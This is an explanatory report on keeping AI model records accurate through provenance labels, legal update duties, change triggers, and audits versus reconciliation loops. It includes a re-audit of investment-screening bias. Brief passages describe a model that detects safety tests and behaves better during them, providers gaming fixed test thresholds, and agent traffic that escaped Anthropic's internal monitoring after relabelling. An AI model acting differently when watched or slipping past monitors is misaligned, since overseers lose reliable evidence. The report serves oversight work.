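The new record contains three more correct entries, but a reader can't tell which they are. If Larkfield then fine-tunes the model again without updating the record, completeness will stay at 95% while more entries become wrong. If an employee replaces an outdated refusal rate with a blank, the record will become more accurate but its completeness score will fall.

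By Erfan and colleagues' figures, a licence entry seems to add about 2.8 points to the OWASP score before any reduction, and an incorrect licence would add as much as a correct one. The 269 models that shared the highest score included many redistributed and quantized versions of well-known models. Their records may be good, but a quantized model whose uploader copied the original's card would score just as well.

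Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, score model cards by comparing their headings and words with a standard template. One of their measures counts a card as matching if at least a quarter of one heading's length matches a template heading. A card could therefore pass with another model's results under the heading "Evaluation". The researchers also found 14 README files, 56.5 GB in total, that contained model weights instead of documentation but would have passed a check that only looked for a README.

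These scores are still useful for finding empty fields, which are easy to detect across millions of models. To estimate accuracy, somebody has to compare a sample of filled fields with the files, logs and test results.

### Recording where each value came from

Larkfield can make most of these errors easier to find by storing a source, a date and a model hash with every value. It should also label each value with one of three types. A measured value comes directly from a file, log or test. A declared value is a statement by a person or company. An inferred value comes from a calculation or prediction. Part of Larkfield's record could look like this, with shortened hashes:

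| Field | Value | Type | Source and date | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 4.5 GB | Measured | Read from the file, 3 March | 4-bit file (9c41…) |
| Unsafe answers | 30 of 600 | Measured | Larkfield's safety test, 5 March | 4-bit file (9c41…) |
| Base training compute | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Declared | Alder-8B's model card, 1 March | Alder-8B (51fa…) |
| Compute for the medical run | Unknown | None | Not on the card, checked 1 March | Alder-8B-Med (d820…) |
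| Total training compute | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Inferred | Sum of runs, assuming the medical run used under 100 billion tokens, 3 March | 4-bit file (9c41…) |

The hash would show that the rate of unsafe answers was copied, because it would identify Alder-8B's files. The source would show that "training_flop" came from a job whose code had changed. The hash and date together would show that a card still described version 4 after a message was lost.

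When the pipeline creates a new version, it should leave the old measurements attached to the old hash and mark those fields as unknown for the new version. Inferred values should not overwrite measured or declared ones. If two sources disagree, the record should keep both values until a person resolves the conflict. When software predicts a value, the source entry should include the software's version and its estimated error rate for that field.

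Required fields must accept "unknown" as a value. Otherwise, a developer who lacks the answer has to guess, enter a placeholder or abandon the record. The entry should include the reason the value is unknown, whether the developer never measured it, declined to disclose it, or left no information that the software could find. Completeness scores should show unknown values separately, so that admitting that a value is unknown doesn't count against a developer more than a wrong answer would.

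This takes more storage and some extra programming. The labels can also be wrong, and recording the source of a false declaration does not correct it. But an auditor can use the extra information to decide where to look, and much of it is already in the pipeline's logs. In MLflow, Larkfield could store the values as version tags instead of in the description, because changing a tag can send a message to the card generator. The documentation lists no such event for editing a description.

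## When rules require a record to be updated

Larkfield can make its pipeline update a record after every change to the model, but few laws require it to. The main update duties apply to companies that develop or release very large models. Most of these duties take effect when a model undergoes a change that the rules call "material", "substantial" or "relevant", and the developer usually decides whether a fine-tune qualifies.

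### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Providers that haven't signed must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

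The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update a model's basic documentation to reflect "relevant changes" in the information it contains, including changes that come with a new version of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The chapter does not define "relevant", but the duty depends on whether the documented information has changed. If a new version accepts images as well as text, the provider must update the entry on input types even if the model is no more dangerous than before.

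This chapter exempts open models that meet certain licence conditions and pose no systemic risk. If Alder-8B meets these conditions, its developer has no duty under the chapter to keep the documentation current. Larkfield has no such duty either, because its fine-tune is far too small to pass the one-third compute test that could make it a provider. A model can therefore change hands several times without anyone being required to give the EU's AI Office an accurate record of it.

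Models that do pose systemic risk fall under a stricter chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. The provider gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The chapter gives five kinds of example:

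- A condition that the provider had listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
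- New evidence suggests that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last two can make a report outdated even if the weights haven't changed. If researchers discovered that a model can detect a standard safety test and behaves better during it, the hash in the report would still match, but the test results would no longer support the same conclusion.

The table combines the main deadlines in the two chapters.

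| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the basic documentation changes | Update it and keep the old version | None stated |
| A deliberate change undermines the risk justification | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Before releasing the change |
| Something else undermines the justification | The same | A "reasonable" time after learning of it |
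| A model remains among the provider's most capable on the market | Send an updated Model Report | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
| The provider approves an updated Model Report or safety framework | Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days |
| A year passes, or the provider has reason to doubt its safety framework | Assess the framework and update it as needed | 12 months, or sooner |
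| A company that builds on the model asks for necessary information | Supply it | 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances |

The safety framework in the table is a company-wide document that describes how the provider assesses and reduces risks. Each update to the framework or a Model Report needs a changelog, a version number and a date. The provider must also keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards up to date for the AI Office, and retain them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

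The five-day deadline is less strict than it looks because it starts only when the provider finishes its own approval process. The provider may also delay delivery by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents are firmer. If a model contributes to a death, the provider must file an initial incident report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement, but it need only correct the Model Report within a "reasonable" time.

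A provider can skip the six-monthly update in three situations:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed since the last report.
2. The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk.

The first exception does not contain the word "materially", so a fine-tune too small to require an immediate update could still mean the provider cannot skip the next six-monthly one.

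Signatories also run quicker tests, which may be automated, to notice changes between full assessments. They choose what triggers these tests, such as a certain amount of time or training compute, and must justify the choice in their framework. A full assessment need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Reynolds recommends similar selective retesting.

A single Model Report may cover several sets of weights. Samwald and colleagues treat versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as one model. The assessment has to cover the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used. A refusal rate in such a report is ambiguous unless the provider names the version it measured.

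The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can recall models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* from AICEP, the Portuguese trade agency. The Commission treats a provider's later fine-tunes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new version of an older model may also get the extra year.

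### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model card can serve as the report. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

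The report has to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No developer has to include the model's lineage, training compute or ordinary refusal rate, so an update could comply with the law and still leave all three out of date.

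SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified".

New York copied much of this wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

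| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a substantially modified model | Before or with release | Before or with release |
| Review of a large developer's framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Publication of a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Summaries of risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
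| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement about a large developer | None | Renewed every two years, when the model changes owner, or when the information changes materially |

New York's disclosure statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Fine-tuning a model would not change any of this information.

New York can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. An investigator can check whether a company kept a promise to produce a new report whenever refusals fall by two percentage points, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use its judgement.

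Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. Suppose a developer publishes a true description of a safeguard, removes the safeguard a month later and leaves the description online. Neither law specifies whether the developer has made a misleading statement.

An older California law, AB 2013, applies to a wider range of companies. According to the opening summary of SB 53, developers must post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, and expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. The law has no compute threshold, so it could apply to a company like Larkfield if the public uses its product.

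### China's filing deadlines

Under China's rules on algorithmic recommendation services, in force since March 2022, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public must file information about its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. It must amend the filing within ten working days of any change to that information, and cancel it within 20 working days of ending the service. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended these duties to generative services that meet the same condition.

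The deadline is clear, but it applies only to information in the filing, such as the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's self-assessment. A fine-tune can leave the first two unchanged. Whether the self-assessment needs amending depends on how detailed it is. If it includes a refusal rate, a new rate should require an amendment, but a general statement that the provider tests its model may remain true after any number of fine-tunes.

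### Triggers in company frameworks

Several developers have published their own rules for repeating a risk assessment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic will also publish a separate analysis in two situations:

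- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed. In this case, it has 30 days to publish.

For public models, this policy therefore requires a separate analysis only when capability increases. A fine-tune that weakened refusals without making the model more capable would not require one, though Anthropic might describe the change in a system card. If Anthropic makes a noteworthy change to a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it will generally report the change in the next one, which could be up to six months later. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year.

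The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covers changes in how the company offers a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

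A finding can also trigger action before a model is released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that recent tests of Astra, then still in development, meant the company could no longer rule out critical hacking capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This shows how quickly a company can disclose a new finding, but OpenAI chose to publish that fast, and one prominent case is little evidence about routine updates.

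Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has replaced numerical triggers for reassessing models with qualitative ones. Its first version, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a further risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The newer criteria are more relevant because compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, but an outsider would find it harder to tell whether Google had complied.

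### Example – Stonewell makes three changes

Stonewell is a fictional developer with annual revenue of $2 billion. It sells access to Birch, a model trained with 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in Europe, California and New York, and it has signed the EU code. In 2027 it makes three separate changes:

1. It trains a small adapter on tax letters, using 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and offers it to customers.
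2. It spends 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on reinforcement learning, which makes Birch much better at writing software.
3. It loosens a filter that had blocked too many ordinary biology questions. The weights stay the same.

| Rule | Small adapter | Large training run | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation | Update any entry that changes | Update the compute total and other changed entries | Update the description of safeguards |
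| EU Model Report | Update before release if the change materially undermines the risk justification | Almost certainly update before release | Update before release if the weaker filter materially undermines the justification |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Depends on Stonewell's own definition | Very likely a new report, before or with release | Unclear |
| Anthropic's policy, if Stonewell had adopted it | Wait for the next Risk Report | Separate analysis if Birch is significantly more capable than models already analysed | Report in the next Risk Report if noteworthy |

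The large run is the easy case because it raises the compute total to 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and makes the model more capable. Under nearly every rule, the record would probably need updating. Stonewell would still have to decide whether the modification was "substantial", but would struggle to argue that it was not.

Training the adapter took one two-millionth of the compute used to train Birch, but that figure is a poor guide to the adapter's effect. The Snowdon run was also small, yet it sharply lowered two safety scores. Stonewell therefore has to test the adapter to find out whether the rules require a full assessment.

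Suppose those tests show that Birch's rate of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 5%. One employee could call this change material because the model now gives two and a half times as many unsafe answers. Another could disagree because the model still refuses 95% of harmful requests and a filter catches most of the unsafe answers. The EU code doesn't set a percentage for deciding whether such a change is material.

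The answer depends partly on what Stonewell wrote in its original Model Report. If the report justified the risk by stating that fewer than 4% of answers were unsafe, the new result clearly undermines that justification. If the report relied mainly on the filter, the justification might still hold. The provider has to describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and it could use numbers. "Unsafe answers exceed 4% on these 1,000 prompts" is a much clearer trigger than "safety performance declines materially".

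It is also unclear whether SB 53 requires a report when the filter is loosened. The law requires a report on a modified "model", and Stonewell could argue that the filter is separate software. But the law defines an AI model broadly, as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, and that definition could cover the filter. The EU code is clearer. It lists weaker safeguards as a reason to reassess the company's framework, and it requires a current description of safeguards whether or not the change is material.

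### A proposal for three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" rarely come with clear thresholds for a model's behaviour. They propose replacing these terms with three triggers, each leading to a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark result moves beyond a set threshold, refusals on a fixed set of prompts change significantly, or the model gains a dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
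| Drift | Measurements of the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a filter, the search system, routing, tools, computation per answer or the tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Despite its name, the capability trigger also covers safety behaviour. If the threshold for unsafe answers were two percentage points, Stonewell's adapter would require a full re-evaluation. The drift trigger could catch subtler changes, such as an updated model answering less often in the format that customers' software expects.

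Under the component trigger, Stonewell would have to disclose the looser filter without first deciding whether the change was material. Such disclosures are now uncommon. Of the nine companies in the Silent Updates Scorecard, eight keep a public changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it. The paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

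Abraham and Bucknall argue that current duties apply mainly to the model's weights, while many changes occur in the software around them. This is a fair criticism of SB 53's wording, but it is less true of the EU's safety chapter, which already mentions tools, computation per answer and safeguards. For the models that chapter covers, the component trigger would mainly add a fixed deadline that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the risk.

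The proposal's list of components also omits the weights, so a provider could fine-tune a model, stay below the capability and drift thresholds, and have nothing to disclose. Adding the hashes of the weights and of any adapter to the list would easily fix this.

### Setting thresholds and gaming them

Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the thresholds. Calibration is partly a statistical problem. Fraser and colleagues found that chance differences in training can move a safety score by several points, so models retrained from one recipe would often cross a two-point threshold. These alarms would be correct about those particular weights, but a provider that retrains every month should expect many of them. A test with too few prompts, however, would miss real changes.

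The main objection is that a provider can game any fixed threshold. If Stonewell knows which 1,000 prompts count, it can train Birch to refuse those and pay less attention to others. The measured rate of unsafe answers could stay at 2% while the rate on new prompts rose to 8%. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders test the model with prompts the provider has not seen. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not end it.

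A provider could also divide one large change into several small ones. Suppose an update requires a full re-evaluation only if it raises the rate of unsafe answers by three percentage points or more, and Stonewell makes four updates that each raise it by two. The rate climbs from 2% to 10%, but no single update reaches the threshold. Requiring providers to compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation can prevent this. After the second update, the rate would be four points higher than in that version, so the model would need a new full evaluation.

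Providers can also exploit vague wording. A provider that wants to avoid a report can conclude that a change was not "substantial", and an investigator would have to argue about what the word means. Gaming a numerical test takes more effort and can leave evidence, such as test prompts in the training data or a large gap between scores on public and private prompts. A numerical threshold combined with a general duty to report other serious changes would be harder to evade than either one alone.

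Providers would probably resist because thresholds add costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make unannounced changes. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim that AI poses the same risks.

Their proposal suits companies that host a model and control every update. It is harder to apply to open weights, because the original developer may never learn that someone has fine-tuned a copy. Larkfield is better placed to apply it, since it hosts its derived model and knows when it changes the weights, the system prompt or a filter. It could adopt the three triggers in its contracts with insurers, even though the laws on frontier models do not require it to.

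## Periodic audits compared with event-driven reconciliation

A trigger in a law or contract has no effect until somebody notices the change that sets it off. Larkfield can look for changes through *periodic audits*, which compare records with models at fixed intervals, such as every six months. Or it can use *event-driven reconciliation*, which checks and corrects a record whenever a person or program reports or detects a change to the model.

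### The case for periodic audits

An audit doesn't depend on anyone reporting a change. On the agreed date, the auditor hashes the files, reruns tests and reads the logs. These checks can reveal a model that somebody replaced outside the usual pipeline, as well as faults in the systems that are supposed to report changes.

In March 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to spend three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that part of the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from this part of the monitoring, so waiting for an alarm from that system would not have revealed the traffic.

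Audits can also be independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. They also accept that many details should stay confidential, so publishing everything can't replace an audit. An outside auditor can read private documents and publish a conclusion, whereas reconciliation software usually belongs to the company whose records it corrects.

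The cost of periodic audits is easy to predict because a company knows how many it will pay for each year. A regulator can also easily check whether an audit took place, which may be one reason Illinois chose yearly third-party audits for its law on large AI developers.

### The case for reconciliation

The main weakness of periodic audits is the delay in detecting changes. If Larkfield replaces its model the day after a half-yearly audit, the record could be wrong for almost six months. A reconciliation program could correct the hash within minutes and start new safety tests the same day. Detecting the change early also makes its cause easier to establish, because the logs still exist and the engineer who made the change remembers it.

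Reconciliation also focuses effort on models that change, so Larkfield would not pay to retest a model whose files and settings are the same as at its last test. Costs are less predictable, however, because a month with ten updates could require ten rounds of tests.

Event-driven reconciliation depends on being notified of each change, but messages between programs can get lost, and some changes produce no message. For example, a hosting company might switch a model to a smaller number format without telling its customers, so nothing would prompt their software to update its records.

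### How a reconciliation loop works

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many computers. The *Controllers* page of its documentation compares programs called controllers to thermostats. A person sets a temperature, and the thermostat repeatedly measures the room and turns equipment on or off to bring it closer to that temperature. Similarly, if a user asks Kubernetes for five copies of a program and only one is running, a controller starts four more.

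Larkfield could use a similar loop for its records. After a report that "alder-8b" has changed, the software would take these steps:

1. Observe the model. It hashes the files that the server has loaded and reads the system prompt, filter settings and number format in use.
2. Compare each field in the record with what it observed.
3. Recalculate the values that it can, such as file size, and start new tests for those that it can't, such as the refusal rate.
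4. Correct the record or, if nobody has approved the new model, withdraw that model.
5. Log the old value, the new value, the evidence and the time.

In the fourth step, a record-keeping loop usually changes the record to fit the model, whereas a thermostat changes the room to fit the setting. If the loop always changed the record, an unapproved model would get an accurate record and stay in service.

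Larkfield should therefore keep approvals separate from measurements. A person sets the approved values, such as the hash of the file that customers may use, and software fills in the measured values. Kubernetes makes a similar division between a "spec", where a user states what should be running, and a "status", where controllers record what is running.

Suppose an engineer loads a new 4-bit file without approval and switches off an input filter to test it. The loop could respond like this:

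| Field | Record | Observed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved file | 9c41… | 7b2e… | Point the name back to 9c41… and alert the release manager |
| Input filter | Approved as on | Off | Switch it back on |
| File size | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | None |
| Unsafe answers | 30 of 600, for 9c41… | No result for 7b2e… | Keep the old result with the old file and test the new one |

Automatic withdrawal could take a sound model offline if the approved list contains a mistake. Larkfield may prefer that the software alert someone, rather than withdraw the model, when there is no earlier approved version to return to.

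Two programs may also try to correct the same record at once. Kubernetes' *How the controller-runtime Cache Actually Works* (2026) describes a simple protection. Every object has a version number, and a program that sends an update includes the number it last read. If another program has changed the object since then, the server rejects the update, and the sender must reread the object. In Larkfield's registry, this would stop a slow safety test from overwriting the entry for a newer model.

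### Rereading the whole state or applying the reported change

When the loop receives the message "filter switched off", it could update just the filter entry, or it could use the message only as a trigger to reread everything. *What is a Controller*, from the older documentation for Kubebuilder, a tool for writing controllers, calls the first design edge-based and the second level-based. The terms come from the signals that hardware sends to a processor.

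Kubernetes controllers respond to a change by reading the current state of the system. According to the documentation for the Kubernetes controller library, the request that starts a controller's work contains an object's name but no information about what happened to it. If somebody deletes a running program, the controller detects the deletion by reading the current state, where the program is missing.

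One successful reread of the current state repairs the effects of earlier lost messages. arc42's *Reconciliation Loops*, a page from a software architecture reference, notes that if a loop also rereads on a schedule, a missed event can delay a correction but not prevent it. Repeated messages are also harmless, because reading the same state twice gives the same result.

Rereading also saves work when changes arrive close together. In Kubebuilder's example, a user starts 1,000 copies of a program. An edge-based controller might update the count of healthy copies 1,000 times, while a level-based one can update it just once. If Larkfield edited its system prompt five times in an hour, it could run the safety tests once, on the final wording.

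Larkfield should log every change, even if it tests only the last, because customers received answers generated with the four earlier prompts. Kubernetes' current library works similarly, with one queue that delivers every change in order and a later queue that merges repeated requests to check the same object.

Rereading a record doesn't reveal changes that are missing from the copy being read. Kubernetes controllers, for example, normally read from a local copy in memory, which can lag behind the server. By default, the controller library resends every object in that copy to the controllers every ten hours. This doesn't fetch anything new from the server, but it lets controllers that inspect systems outside Kubernetes catch changes those systems don't report.

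Larkfield could easily make this mistake. A nightly job that compares the model card with the hash stored in the registry would show a match even if the server had loaded another file, so the job has to hash the file on the server. In large installations, controllers can also fall behind and make decisions from outdated information, as the Kubernetes enhancement proposal *KEP-5647* describes.

### How long a record stays current

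Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, studied a similar problem with copies of web pages, which become outdated when the originals change between visits. Auditors can use their formulas to compare audit schedules.

Suppose changes to a model arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per month. An auditor corrects the whole record every I months. The chance that no change has occurred t months after an audit is e<sup>−λt</sup>. The share of time that the record is current is the average of this chance over the interval between audits:

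(1/I) ∫₀<sup>I</sup> e<sup>−λt</sup> dt = (1 − e<sup>−λI</sup>) / (λI).

With two changes a month and half-yearly audits, λI is 12 and the record is current about 8% of the time.

| Time between audits | Share of time the record is current |
|---|---|
| Six months | 8% |
| Three months | 17% |
| One month | 43% |
| One week | 80% |
| One day | 97% |

The half-yearly figure is low because the first change comes, on average, two weeks after an audit, and the record is then wrong until the next audit. To keep the record current 90% of the time, Larkfield would need an audit about every three days, or roughly 110 a year. For a model that changes once a year, half-yearly audits would keep the record current 79% of the time.

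Now suppose Larkfield uses a reconciliation loop. It receives notice of each change with probability 0.9 and corrects the record at once. If the loop rereads everything, the record is current whenever the latest change was reported, regardless of how many earlier ones were missed. That gives 90% without any audits. Half-yearly audits add a little, because they also repair the record after a missed change:

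0.9 + 0.1 × 0.083 ≈ 0.91.

If the loop applies only the reported changes, each missed change leaves an error that later messages don't fix. Missed changes arrive at a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a month, so with half-yearly audits the share is

(1 − e<sup>−0.2 × 6</sup>) / (0.2 × 6) ≈ 0.58.

Without audits, the chance that such a record is free of errors after t months is e<sup>−0.2t</sup>. It falls to 30% after six months and 9% after a year.

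| Method | No audits | Half-yearly audits | Monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | Falls towards zero | 8% | 43% |
| Applying only reported changes | Falls towards zero | 58% | 91% |
| Rereading everything | 90% | 91% | 94% |

The two changes a month and the 90% are illustrative figures, not measurements from real companies. They show why reconciliation can be efficient, because the rereading loop would run about 22 times a year to achieve what would take about 110 audits.

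Under the formula, a record is either current or not, so a misspelt filename counts as much as an outdated refusal rate. The formula also doesn't show how long errors last, which Cho and Garcia-Molina measure separately as age. Age is zero while a copy is current and otherwise the time since it became outdated. With two changes a month, the average age is about two and a half months under half-yearly audits and about a week under monthly ones.

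### Testing the assumptions

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that changes arrive at random against four months of data from 270 websites and found that it described changes to web pages well. It may describe model updates less well, because companies plan many of them. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov, 2016) analyses outdated copies without assuming that changes arrive at random.

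Periodic audits can keep a record current for much more of the time when changes are clustered. Suppose Larkfield still makes 12 changes every six months on average, but in bursts of 12 within a day or so, with the bursts arriving at random. The record then becomes outdated once per burst, and half-yearly audits keep it current 63% of the time instead of 8%. If the changes come at regular intervals, twice a month, the share drops to about 4%, because there is never a long quiet period after an audit. When changes follow a calendar, the date of the audit matters as well as the interval. A company that retrains on the first of every month would keep its record current for much longer with a monthly audit on the second than with one on the thirtieth.

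Delays reduce the benefit of both methods. If a reconciliation loop is notified of every change but the new safety tests take a week, the safety record is current e<sup>−2 × 0.23</sup>, or 63%, of the time. With a one-day delay, it is current 94% of the time. If an auditor corrects the record a month after examining the model, half-yearly audits keep it current about 1% of the time instead of 8%.

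For planned updates, Larkfield can avoid the delay by finishing the tests before it releases the new version. Customers wait longer for the update, but the record is accurate from the first day. This doesn't work for changes that Larkfield doesn't control.

The calculation is most sensitive to changes that never produce an event. The 90% for rereading assumes that the loop detects a missed change on its next read. Suppose instead that one change in ten is of a kind the loop can't detect, such as a new filter inside another company's service, and that it is always notified of the other nine. Later rereads won't correct the resulting errors, so rereading does no better than applying reported changes. The figure is then 58% with half-yearly audits and falls gradually towards zero without them.

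So audits may add far more than the one percentage point in the table, provided that the auditor examines evidence that the loop doesn't. An auditor who reads the same registry fields with similar software would add very little, but one who tests the model's answers, inspects the server and interviews engineers could find whole types of change that the loop was not built to detect.

### Example – Five small changes

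Larkfield requires a full safety evaluation when the rate of unsafe answers rises by one percentage point or more. It makes five updates to its model. For simplicity, the table gives true rates, which Larkfield could only estimate.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Change from the previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully tested) | 2.0% | | |
| 2 | 2.6% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 3.1% | +0.5 | +1.1 |
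| 4 | 3.8% | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| 5 | 4.3% | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| 6 | 4.9% | +0.6 | +2.9 |

As with Stonewell's four updates, no single update reaches the threshold, although together the five more than double the rate. If each version were compared with the last fully tested one, version 3 would need a new evaluation. Version 3 would then become the baseline, and version 5, whose rate is 1.2 points higher, would need another.

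The comparison also requires fewer prompts. By the formula used earlier for retests, Larkfield would need about 9,800 prompts per model to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.6% reliably, but only about 620 to detect a rise from 2.0% to 4.9%. A company that ran 600 prompts after each update could find no significant change five times in a row even though its model had become much less safe.

If Larkfield resets the baseline after every full evaluation, the rate could keep rising by a point or so each time. Larkfield should also set a fixed limit, such as 4%, that no version may exceed. Version 5 would then fail even though the full evaluation of version 3 had reset the baseline.

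To make these comparisons, Larkfield has to keep the last fully tested version runnable. Customers of a hosted model can't do this if the provider retires the old version, but they can save its answers to the test prompts so that a new grader can mark the old and new answers together.

### An audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target*, a November 2026 study by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich, measured how accurately a single audit still described the models a year later. Facchini set up language models as screening tools for an investment fund. Each model received a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the name and pronouns, which signalled origin and gender.

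The study included 248,400 calls to models in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available in the same way by the second.

| Model in the first round | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available for both later rounds, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
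| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Removed from Together AI's shared service on 14 May 2026 |

DeepSeek and Mistral had published the weights of their models, so an auditor could in principle have run those models elsewhere. Google had not, so nobody outside the company could repeat the original test of gemini-2.0-flash.

The surviving OpenAI model had a dated name, which is supposed to identify one fixed snapshot. Facchini sent it identical prompts a year later and compared nine effects of founders' names and universities. Taken together, the effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders in 2025, and about €13,000 more in 2026. A preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared.

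This is good evidence that the overall pattern changed but weak evidence about any one effect. The study used 36 founder names, and when Facchini used names instead of individual calls as the unit of analysis, none of the nine separate changes was statistically significant. A third test, five weeks after the second, detected no further change in this model, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation for the change over the year, although three of the nine effects moved by similar amounts in both periods.

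Facchini could not identify the cause. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but nothing shows that such a change was responsible here. The 2025 test also did not save the model name returned with each answer, so the evidence that gpt-4.1 produced those answers comes from the program that sent the requests.

For other models in the study, real changes were hard to tell from noise. The advantage that GPT-5.6 Sol gave to elite founders appeared to halve within five weeks, but it had moved almost as much between the first and second halves of a single test, which Facchini interprets as instability. The advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave them grew clearly over the same five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. The test was repeated only once per model, so the study can't show how much of this was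 ordinary variation.

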